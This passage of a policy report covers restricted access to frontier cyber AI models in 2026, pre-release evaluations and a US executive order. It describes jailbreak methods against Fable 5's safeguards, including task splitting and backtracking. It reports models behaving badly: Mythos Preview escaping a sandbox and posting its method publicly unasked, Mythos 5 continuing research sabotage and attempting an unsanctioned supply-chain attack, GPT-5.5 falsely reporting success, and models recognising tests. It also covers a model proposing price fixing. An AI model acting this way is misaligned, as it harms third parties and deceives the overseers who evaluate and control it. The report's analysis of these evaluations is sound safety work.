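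OpenAI's program differed from Anthropic's more at the basic level of access than at the highest. An individual could get basic access by photographing a government-issued ID, which an outside firm called Persona checked. But the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the best tools required a further application, and he doubted that this was very different from Anthropic's approach.

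By May 7 OpenAI offered three levels of access to GPT-5.5, its newest model. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrated them with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When a user asks for a working exploit to check that a repair has succeeded, the ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a tool that detects vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but declines to attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the third level, carries out the attack. OpenAI reserved that level for selected users with a specialised need, such as authorised penetration testers, and paired it with stronger verification and monitoring.

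OpenAI designed GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable. This is the main difference from Glasswing. Someone who jailbroke the public GPT-5.5 could get roughly what the restricted version offered, so OpenAI risked less by admitting the wrong person and could admit many more people. In April, jailbreaking a public Claude model would not have given anyone the abilities of Mythos Preview. This difference in risk may explain Anthropic's narrower selection as much as any difference in philosophy does.

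OpenAI acknowledged in *Request Daybreak Access* that it did not expect its checks to prevent all misuse. Daybreak is the product line that Trusted Access later became part of.

### Getting in, being refused and being removed

In early June, Anthropic was still working on a formal program for deciding who could use its less restricted models, Axios reported. It already had a smaller scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which it began in the spring for security professionals whose work its public models kept blocking. At first the scheme was free, covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, and required applicants to let Anthropic retain their data. In August, Anthropic announced an expansion in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, along with $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers.

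On October 6 the program became the main way to get a Mythos model, and Anthropic moved the existing Glasswing members into it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers.

- **Defense Access** is for jobs such as responding to incidents and checking reported flaws. Individuals can apply as well as organisations, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- **Red Team Access** is for organisations whose work is to attack systems with permission. Each may have up to 75 users, and the target is two weeks.
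- **Specialized Access** is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, aircraft software and transfers between banks. Each organisation may have up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government and sets no deadline.

An individual applicant must show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration-testing firm can qualify for the second tier if it has a recognised accreditation or was recently credited in public with finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, public information about its services and proof of recent work. Second-tier users need phishing-resistant logins, and their organisation must run background checks. Nobody may use any tier for extortion, election interference or physical damage, among other things.

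Published criteria like these let a small company see which ones it doesn't meet. Anthropic's program came to resemble OpenAI's in this respect, but the government's role in the top tier made it differ in another.

| | Project Glasswing, spring 2026 | OpenAI's Trusted Access | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, from October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Anthropic | OpenAI, with automated identity checks for individuals | Anthropic, jointly reviewing the top tier with the US government |
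| Basis | Importance of the organisation's software; security requirements | Identity and defensive purpose; further approval for the most permissive models | Identity or business registration, evidence of security work, security controls |
| After a refusal | No announced appeal | No retry or appeal, according to a support reply | New application after seven days |
| Logging | Monitoring without blocking | Automated monitoring; possible limits on customers who want no data kept | Data retention, with exemptions for some organisations |
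| Removal | No published procedure | Loss of access if required account security lapses | At Anthropic's sole discretion if it sees violations |

Neither company offers much to an applicant who thinks it has made a mistake. In the OpenAI forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user posted a reply from OpenAI's support staff, who said they could not override or explain a failed verification and that the program allowed no appeals. The user blamed a bug, since Persona had accepted the ID and the website kept offering another attempt. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens. But automatic checks protect applicants from favouritism by removing human discretion, which also leaves them nobody to ask when a check goes wrong. Anthropic's rule is more lenient because a rejected applicant can try again a week later with better evidence, though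 Anthropic still makes the decision.

OpenAI may withdraw an individual's approval if they switch off its Advanced Account Security or no longer have a hardware key, a small device that proves who is logging in. They can regain access by fixing the problem. Organisations face a bigger risk because the addendum they sign removes OpenAI's usual limits on a customer's liability. An organisation that is careless with its logins could in principle owe far more than it paid for the service. That gives customers a strong reason to guard their accounts, and may also put off small organisations.

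OpenAI limits Trusted Access to a customer's internal work. Anthropic also limits customers to internal use by default, but security firms can apply separately to use the model for clients, provided that the firms' own staff operate it and review the results.

### From 50 organisations to 200

Around the end of April, Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70 companies to Glasswing, and the White House objected. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* put the planned total at about 120 organisations and attributed the objection to concerns about security and computing capacity. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, the presidential adviser David Sacks and other officials believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. The government had its own interest because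 the National Security Agency was already using Mythos Preview. The Pentagon was also using it to find and patch flaws across the government, even while trying to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over military uses.

In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson denied that computing power was a constraint and called the talks about new members collaborative. The episode was an early sign that the company was not entirely free to choose its customers.

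On June 2 Anthropic expanded the program by about 150 organisations. The White House had reportedly opposed an expansion half that size. Anthropic said the expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the security industry and the US government. The new members came from more than 15 countries. Many worked in power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware, which the first group had hardly covered, or maintained code that many other organisations rely on. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among those admitted. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before starting.

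On April 7, the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, a small group from a private Discord channel began using Mythos Preview without permission. One member was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which summarised Bloomberg's reporting, the group combined that person's access with information from a data leak at another company. They used the model for harmless tasks. Fortune (2026) reported two weeks later that they still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems.

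Vetting partners would not have stopped this, because the group got in through a supplier. Monitoring for dangerous requests would probably not have caught it either, since the group made none. Detecting an unauthorized user who makes only harmless requests takes a different kind of check.

In June Anthropic predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. Giving them access would be a different undertaking from Glasswing, because a compromise becomes more likely as the number of accounts grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation has 50 users and that each account independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being compromised in a given year. The chance of at least one compromise among *n* accounts that year is then 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

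| Organisations | Accounts | Expected compromises per year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,500 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 200 | 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 5,000,000 | 500 | Almost 100% |

A developer that gives access to 50 organisations can reasonably hope to get through a year without an incident, but one that gives access to 100,000 has to expect more than one a day and needs to notice each one and close the account quickly. To expect only one a year, it would have to reduce the risk per account to 1 in 5 million.

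The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. At 1 in 1,000, even the original 50 organisations would have a 92% chance of an incident. The independence assumption is also wrong in practice, because one broken login system could expose every account at a company. For the same average rate, such linked failures make years without any incident more common and the bad years worse. Limiting each of 200 organisations to 25 users would reduce the chance from 63% to 39%.

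### Marketing, favouritism and accountability

Some critics saw Glasswing as advertising. Schneier called it "a fantastic PR move", blamed the press for repeating Anthropic's claims, and denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic agrees that many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws, but it claims that Mythos Preview has an advantage with the most sophisticated flaws and with turning flaws into working attacks. Outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, also found the model unusually strong at carrying out complete attacks. Schneier's objection is therefore a stronger argument against the publicity about finding bugs than against the decision to restrict the model.

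Axios observed that selective access let both companies keep dangerous abilities away from criminals and still profit from those abilities while they considered going public. Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of a Mythos-class model, which suggests the restrictions were not purely for publicity. How much of a sacrifice this was depends partly on whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the public. Anthropic insisted that it did, but the White House doubted it.

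The choice of partners also drew criticism. Most of the launch partners were very large American companies, and two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products in competition with firms that had no access. Axios, in the article that called the two developers "kingmakers", described security vendors, researchers and infrastructure operators scrambling for access, and questioned whether companies that had it would build products that others could not match. Some omissions were also odd. Tech Brew (2026) noted a report that CISA, the federal agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity, did not have Mythos Preview while the Discord group did.

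Anthropic answered that fixing widely used software protects everyone who uses it, including people outside Glasswing. Repairing a flaw in Windows or a common web browser does help a small clinic as much as a bank, which is a good reason to start with the largest suppliers. The argument is less persuasive when a security vendor uses the model privately to improve its own products, because the benefit goes mainly to paying customers. Anthropic also pointed to its donations, its open-source scanning and the tools it was releasing to other security teams, and the June expansion did bring in other kinds of organisations. OpenAI pointed to its open application process, although its most permissive models still went first to a small group.

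An essay in Just Security objected mainly to a company drawing up the list, rather than to who was on it. Anthropic's choices in April seemed reasonable, the essay said, but the public had no say in them, and the next developer might look at the same abilities and decide to release the model to everyone. Better admission criteria would not meet this objection, since a company that writes good criteria can also rewrite them. Anthropic had partly conceded the point at the launch by suggesting that an independent body, with members from business and government, might be the best home for this work in the medium term. It did not propose a date or explain who would appoint the members.

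## April to June 2026: what outside testers checked before release

Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders test early versions of their strongest models before releasing the models in spring 2026. The testers included two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, and private evaluators such as METR.

Testers can run several kinds of test on a dangerous model before release. Capability tests measure what the model can do without safeguards, such as finding and exploiting a flaw without help. Testers often use a version with few refusals, since a refusal would hide a skill that a jailbreak could unlock. Safeguard tests measure how much expert effort it takes to get harmful help from the model while its protections are on. Conduct tests check for bad behaviour that nobody requested, such as deceiving a user or sabotaging a task.

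### Breaking into a simulated company

UK AISI's simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level challenges, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

Each challenge tests one skill, but a real attack takes dozens of steps across many machines. So the institute built "cyber ranges", simulated networks with common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. One range, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to controlling all of it. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps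 on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

The simulated company had no staff defending its network, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but the institute could not say how the model would perform against good defences. The test may have understated the model's ability in one respect, because the institute limited each attempt to 100 million tokens and the model was still improving when it reached the limit.

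In May the institute tested a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that the April version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could easily be luck, since a 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 runs from about 7% to 65%. Luck is a less likely explanation for the Cooling Tower result. These results apply only to the version tested, and partners may later use a better one.

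The tests also become outdated quickly. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both substantially exceeded that pace.

### What Mythos 5 could do

UK AISI tested early checkpoints of Mythos 5 and judged its cyber skills similar to those of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 quotes the results. Mythos 5 finished the test range The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts but never finished another, Cooling Tower. A harder range, "Doing Life", added antivirus software on every machine and other basic defences. No model had finished it, but Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other model.

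Anthropic's own tests showed a clearer improvement in writing exploits. The models started from known crashes in an old version of Firefox with some of its protections removed. Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88% of 250 trials, compared with 71% for Mythos Preview and 9% for Opus 4.8, the best Claude model then available to the public.

Even so, Anthropic put Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, which covers models that need human help to complete large operations. The upper tier is for models that can run entire operations alone, invent new methods of attack and adapt to keep their access. Taking over a small undefended network does not meet that definition. But Anthropic wrote the definition, and it added the extra safeguards to Fable 5 even though the model was in the lower tier.

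METR examined the risk that Mythos 5 might automate AI research. It used an API to run a pre-release version on 38 of its hardest software tasks, including some that no public model it had evaluated had solved. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR acknowledged that its tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and that a more confident answer would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

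The biology results were more worrying. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist beat all three teams with a plant disease specialist. A panel from the consultancy Deloitte found Mythos 5 more capable than Mythos Preview. Anthropic decided that the model did not cross its threshold for helping to develop new kinds of biological weapon, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

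### Attacks on Fable 5's safeguards

Fable 5's cyber safeguards work in two stages. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

Anthropic wrote attack tasks to test this system, such as exploiting a flaw or building ransomware. It kept them easy enough for older Claude models to complete most of the time, so that a failure would suggest that the safeguards had stopped the model rather than that it lacked the skill. Most outside testers used these tasks, but UK AISI and one partner that Anthropic did not name chose their own approach. The company's chapter on cyber tests does not mention CAISI.

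| Tester | What it attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions; some multi-step attacks, but no reliable way to complete long ones |
| Gray Swan, private contest | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Gray Swan, public contest | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks |
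| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier attack; about five more on another method | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | The classifiers, on one ransomware task | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not given | Uneven blocking of borderline requests; no task completed |
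| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |

Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 without safety training. The attacker could split a task into harmless-looking pieces and backtrack whenever the safeguards blocked it. It completed 5% of the tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards.

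Fable 5 was clearly much harder to misuse than earlier Claude models. But the largest contest used a different model with a different probe, and the contestants could not run highly automated attacks because they had no API access. They also could not rewind a conversation after a block. UK AISI combined manual and automated methods and got further in a few days than the contestants did in about 1,000 hours. It warned against ranking Fable 5 against other models by how long this took, because its testing period was short and it had to adapt its methods.

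### Tests of the model's own conduct

UK AISI also tested whether Mythos 5 would sabotage research while working as an AI research assistant. The model never started any sabotage. The testers then gave it records of a task in which an assistant had apparently begun to sabotage the research, and had it continue the task. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Such a situation may never arise in ordinary use, and the institute was unsure how much the result mattered, but it called the increase noteworthy.

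Andon Labs, a private testing firm, had Fable 5 compete against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at running a simulated vending machine business, with a warning that only the most profitable would survive. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, which it described in its reasoning as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but it refused to commit insurance fraud.

That remark shows why conduct is hard to test. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. When shown pairs of records, one from real use and one imitation, Mythos 5 picked out the real one 84% of the time, compared with 72% for Mythos Preview. Models do not always mention in their written reasoning that they suspect a test. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity during the main behavioural test and, in about 29% of conversations, found signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested. The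 Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that these signs were most common in the scenarios that mattered most, such as those testing whether the model would resist shutdown. It argues that test results alone are therefore a weaker basis for policy than many rules assume.

### The tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April, OpenAI gave CAISI and UK AISI a version representative of the planned release and another that refused fewer cyber requests. CAISI's experts switched to the second version when the first refused. They found GPT-5.5 only marginally more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex in hands-on cyber work, though it beat earlier GPT models on CAISI's standard tests. OpenAI published no figures from CAISI.

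In UK AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 performed close to Mythos Preview. It solved 67% of expert-level tasks on a single try, with a margin of error of 16 points, and finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's tests showed a much larger gap. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a complete attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview reached 69% of the milestones and GPT-5.5 reached 34%. Each company could cite some of these results in support of its own release decision.

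The private security firm Irregular tested GPT-5.5 on 11 long attack scenarios. The model solved 7 of them at least once, but 26% of its attempts succeeded, up from 9% for GPT-5.4. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a programming task that was impossible to complete. The model falsely reported success in 29% of trials, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

In July, OpenAI relied much more on automated attacks to test GPT-5.6. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used over 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI planned to continue such attacks after release. UK AISI and Apollo also tested the model.

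### What a bad result could do

No outside tester could delay or stop a release. Anthropic treats outside results as evidence for its own launch decision, and its Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement on how a model affects risk. Anthropic launched Fable 5 while UK AISI was still trying to extend its partial jailbreak. A report about the safeguards led to the US government's June letter, and CAISI then tested the safeguards again.

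Some testers had more control than others over what the public learned. UK AISI published its own account of testing Mythos Preview, including the weaknesses of its tests. For Mythos 5, Anthropic quoted UK AISI at length and printed an excerpt from METR's report, including METR's doubts. It summarised the work of Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and ALICE in its own words, and did not say whether they could have published over its objections. When Anthropic described the outside tests of Mythos Preview's research abilities, it named METR and the research group Epoch AI, but said only that it had taken their findings into account. Outsiders without access to the models had to rely on these published accounts. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for example, assessed how transparent and verifiable the company's reporting was, without testing the models.

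Few testers saw exactly what customers would get. UK AISI had Fable 5's final cyber safeguards, but it ran its capability tests on earlier checkpoints of the underlying model. METR also had a pre-release version. Even a test of the final product can go out of date, because the developer can change a hosted model at any time. Two days after launch, Anthropic revised a different Fable 5 safeguard, one that limited help with building rival AI models.

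### Why passing cannot rule out a jailbreak

The private Gray Swan contest produced no jailbreak in 2,000 submissions. If we generously assume that the submissions were independent and that each had the same chance *p* of success, the chance of 2,000 failures is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰. This is 5% when *p* is about 0.15%, so the contest can't rule out a success rate that high at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made another 2,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

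A test that finds no jailbreak is less reassuring because real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from each block, and one of them may find a method that no contestant thought of, then share the jailbreak with thousands of others. In February UK AISI had published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated way to create universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying it on Fable 5's safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. This is decent evidence that the safeguards resist that method, but very little evidence that they would resist a new one.

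Anthropic's standard was more modest. It expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and promised to update them quickly if someone published a universal jailbreak. Testers can check such a claim in a few weeks, but its value depends on how quickly the company notices and fixes a jailbreak.

Short capability tests have the opposite weakness, because a model may fail only for lack of time. An outside partner tested Mythos Preview on an unpublished AI research problem. The model found four of the five key insights, and the partner partly blamed time limits for the one it missed. High scores can also mislead, because some successes may not reflect the skill a test was designed to measure. In July UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability tests.

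Conduct tests can only cover the situations that testers think of. During Anthropic's internal trials, an early version of Mythos Preview escaped from a restricted computer, as a tester had asked it to, and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic admitted that its automated tests had not shown how serious such behaviour could be, because they were poor at imitating long sessions on networked computers. UK AISI acknowledged that its own tests of Mythos 5 covered only sabotage of research. In a later cyber test at the institute, Mythos 5 attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack on real people and organisations, trying to tamper with software that others rely on. Ticong reported that a human rejected the code and that investigators found no real-world harm.

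### Independent of whom?

UK AISI can choose its own tests and doesn't rely on developers for income, but it needs them to provide models and technical access. Its more realistic conduct tests, for example, came out of joint research with Anthropic and used a non-public feature of the company's API. Anthropic paused some outside cyber tests after the supply-chain incident, and in September it withheld Mythos 5.1.

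Bounties reward people for breaking a developer's safeguards, which gives private testers less reason to go easy on the developer. But Anthropic still set the tasks for the Fable 5 contests, decided which attacks counted and limited the tools contestants could use. A tester can therefore report its findings honestly without having had any say in what it was allowed to test.

METR stated its doubts about Mythos 5, but its conclusion rested partly on information that Anthropic had selected. METR could not search the company's records for evidence against that conclusion, and it did not get access close to an employee's until October.

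## May and June 2026: the US government sets up its own pre-release review

Until May 2026 the US government tested frontier models because developers invited it to, and it had no formal role in deciding who else could use them. Under the executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, officials would judge which models had dangerous cyber skills, get access to them before other partners did, and help pick those partners, if the developer agreed.

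### CAISI's five agreements

On May 5 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release. According to NIST, developers frequently supply versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the tests can happen in classified settings. That helps with subjects such as nuclear weapons, where a private evaluator may not be allowed to know the right answers.

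CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased leading models. It did not say how many took place before a release, or whether any changed a developer's plans.

CAISI's position was shaky. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that its director, Chris Fall, had only recently replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee whom officials had reportedly pushed out after four days. The Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website within a week of publishing it. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, could not establish why.

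### The order Trump refused to sign

Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the White House was meanwhile considering an executive order that might give officials a formal role in vetting all new models. Some officials wanted the government to see models first but not to be able to block them. Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to Trump, went further on May 6, saying that future models might be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration can keep a medicine off the market, so this sounded like licensing. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that other officials had to walk it back.

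Officials also disagreed about who should do the testing. The Commerce Department already had CAISI, but according to Lawfare's *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, proposed a new evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence.

The draft order only invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days. The White House asked the leaders of five AI companies to a signing ceremony on May 21. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and the presidential adviser David Sacks had all spoken to Trump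 since the previous evening. Sacks reportedly argued that a voluntary review could become compulsory and cause the United States to lose its lead over China. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Trump told reporters the order "could have been a blocker".

Twelve days later, without a ceremony, Trump signed nearly the same text he had rejected. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* had published the draft in full. The signed order cut the draft's 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). It also required agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary, where the draft had named only the director of NIST. Both versions were voluntary and contained the clause disclaiming any mandatory licence.

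The cut to 30 days was still a substantial change. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had the staff for 90-day reviews, and cited the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who had noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. If all six had qualified and each review had lasted the full 90 days, the government would have had about six models under review at any time, compared with two if reviews had lasted 30 days.

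A long review also delays defenders' access to a model. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on February 24. If the company had submitted the model to the government that day and waited the full 90 days, its partners would have started work on May 25. Those partners had actually found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May 22. A 30-day review would have let them start on March 26, before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing.

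### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 covers new models, and section 2(d) covers the software flaws those models find. Together they give the government a role in most of the decisions that Anthropic had made for Glasswing.

| Clause | Under the order | In spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3(a) | Officials set a classified cyber benchmark, and the head of the NSA decides what counts as a covered frontier model | Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release |
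| 3(b)(i) | A developer can ask whether an unfinished model qualifies | Each developer applied its own policy |
| 3(b)(ii) | The government can have the model for up to 30 days before other partners | The developer chose the testers and the timetable |
| 3(b)(iii) | The developer and the government select partners together | Anthropic selected about 50 organisations |
| 2(d) | A clearinghouse led by the Treasury coordinates scanning and patching | Anthropic and its partners arranged this themselves |

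The order leaves the rest to the developer, including the safeguards, the price, the monitoring of users and the date of public release.

**Section 3(a)** gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring a model's cyber skills and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. Its director makes the "determination" after consulting other officials. Read literally, the Federal Register text lets the director choose the threshold, but commentators generally took it to include rulings on individual models. Only cyber skills count, so a model that could help design a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

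Designation has no legal effect by itself and only identifies the models to which the voluntary steps apply. But because the criteria are secret, developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, as the law firm Ropes & Gray warned, and the public cannot comment on them as it usually can on federal standards. Hiding the test questions makes sense because developers could otherwise train models to pass or fail. That reason is weaker for hiding the threshold or the results. When Anthropic made its own judgement about Mythos Preview, it published much of the evidence, and critics such as Bruce Schneier could dispute it.

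The order also moved the work away from CAISI, the body with the most experience of it. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) pointed out that the text gives CAISI no role. Agencies need only consult its parent institute, through the Commerce Secretary. A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo's summary of that report named Cairncross as one of the officials responsible and said some in the administration thought the order gave CAISI's existing job to a new group. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on June 26. His *CAISI Letter* (2026) welcomed the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible, partly because its reports had exposed security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Much of the industry also preferred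 CAISI as its point of contact, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT.

Under section 3(b)(i) of the order, a developer may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. The order sets no deadline for the answer, so a cautious company that waited for the answer before starting the 30 days could be delayed by much more than a month.

Section 3(b)(ii) of the order provides for government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* stressed this timing. Much of the press wrongly described the 30 days as a review before public release, which comes later, at a time the order does not specify. The government's access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use, which the agencies still had to work out with developers.

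The order also does not specify what the government should do with the model during those days. It does not require officials to tell software makers about any flaws they find, and an agency that also spies might prefer to keep some of them secret. Three days after the signing, Trump issued a separate memorandum, NSPM-11, which directed national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. Early access to a model would also let those agencies try a tool they wanted.

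The final order also does not address what happens when a model looks too dangerous to release. Mitchell (2026) had reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* that the draft put off this question. It was also unclear whether developers could let allied governments test a model during the review, an issue an industry source had raised with Axios when the window was still 90 days. Under a strict reading, UK AISI would have to wait with the other partners.

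Under section 3(b)(iii), the developer and the government "collaborate" to select the trusted partners that get early access. The order does not define the term, set admission criteria or limit how long access can stay restricted. It also does not specify who decides when the developer and the government disagree, as Anthropic and the White House did in the spring over Glasswing's expansion.

Just Security described an extreme case in which the NSA designates a model by a secret procedure, and the government and the developer then keep it within a small circle of partners indefinitely. The text permits this, but the developer would have to give up most of its potential customers for as long as the arrangement lasted, which few companies would do willingly.

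Section 3(c) bars officials from treating section 3 as authority for compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. Section 5(a) preserves agencies' other powers, so this limit did not prevent the June letter to Anthropic. The government also gave up very little power by including it. Just Security pointed out that the order invoked no specific statute, and argued that courts would quickly have stopped a licensing scheme without one.

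A company could not enforce the disclaimer in court, because under section 5(c) the order creates no rights that anyone can assert there against the government. If a 30-day review lasted 60 days, the developer could stop cooperating, but it could not sue under the order.

### The clearinghouse for software flaws

Section 2(d) addresses the backlog of unrepaired flaws that Glasswing had exposed. The Treasury had 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the NSA, CISA, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Company participation is voluntary. The clearinghouse coordinates scanning so that groups do not search the same code and send its maintainers duplicate reports. It also looks for flaws, confirms that reported ones are real, decides which are most urgent and helps distribute patches.

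The choice of the Treasury puzzled people in the industry because CISA and NIST usually handle software flaws. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggested that the choice reflected the influence of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had helped lead the White House's response to Mythos Preview. In April he had called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model.

The administration launched the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse was already receiving and ranking flaws, but gave no figures. A senior official told reporters that Gold Eagle would use closed models, including Mythos, to look for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Outsiders could send in reports through a platform built with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

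A shared service with enough staff could have examined part of Anthropic's backlog of findings. It would have helped less with repairing the code, which would still have fallen to overworked volunteers. Funding was also uncertain, because the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Service also noted that a central store of such findings could attract attackers.

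Companies also had a legal reason to hesitate. A bank that reports a flaw creates a record that it knew about it. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) quotes a cybersecurity lawyer who warned that this could expose the bank to regulators or lawsuits. Ropes & Gray thought a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information might protect participants, but advised them to check that it covered what they planned to share. By August, experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises overblown, though they expected some help in deciding what to patch first.

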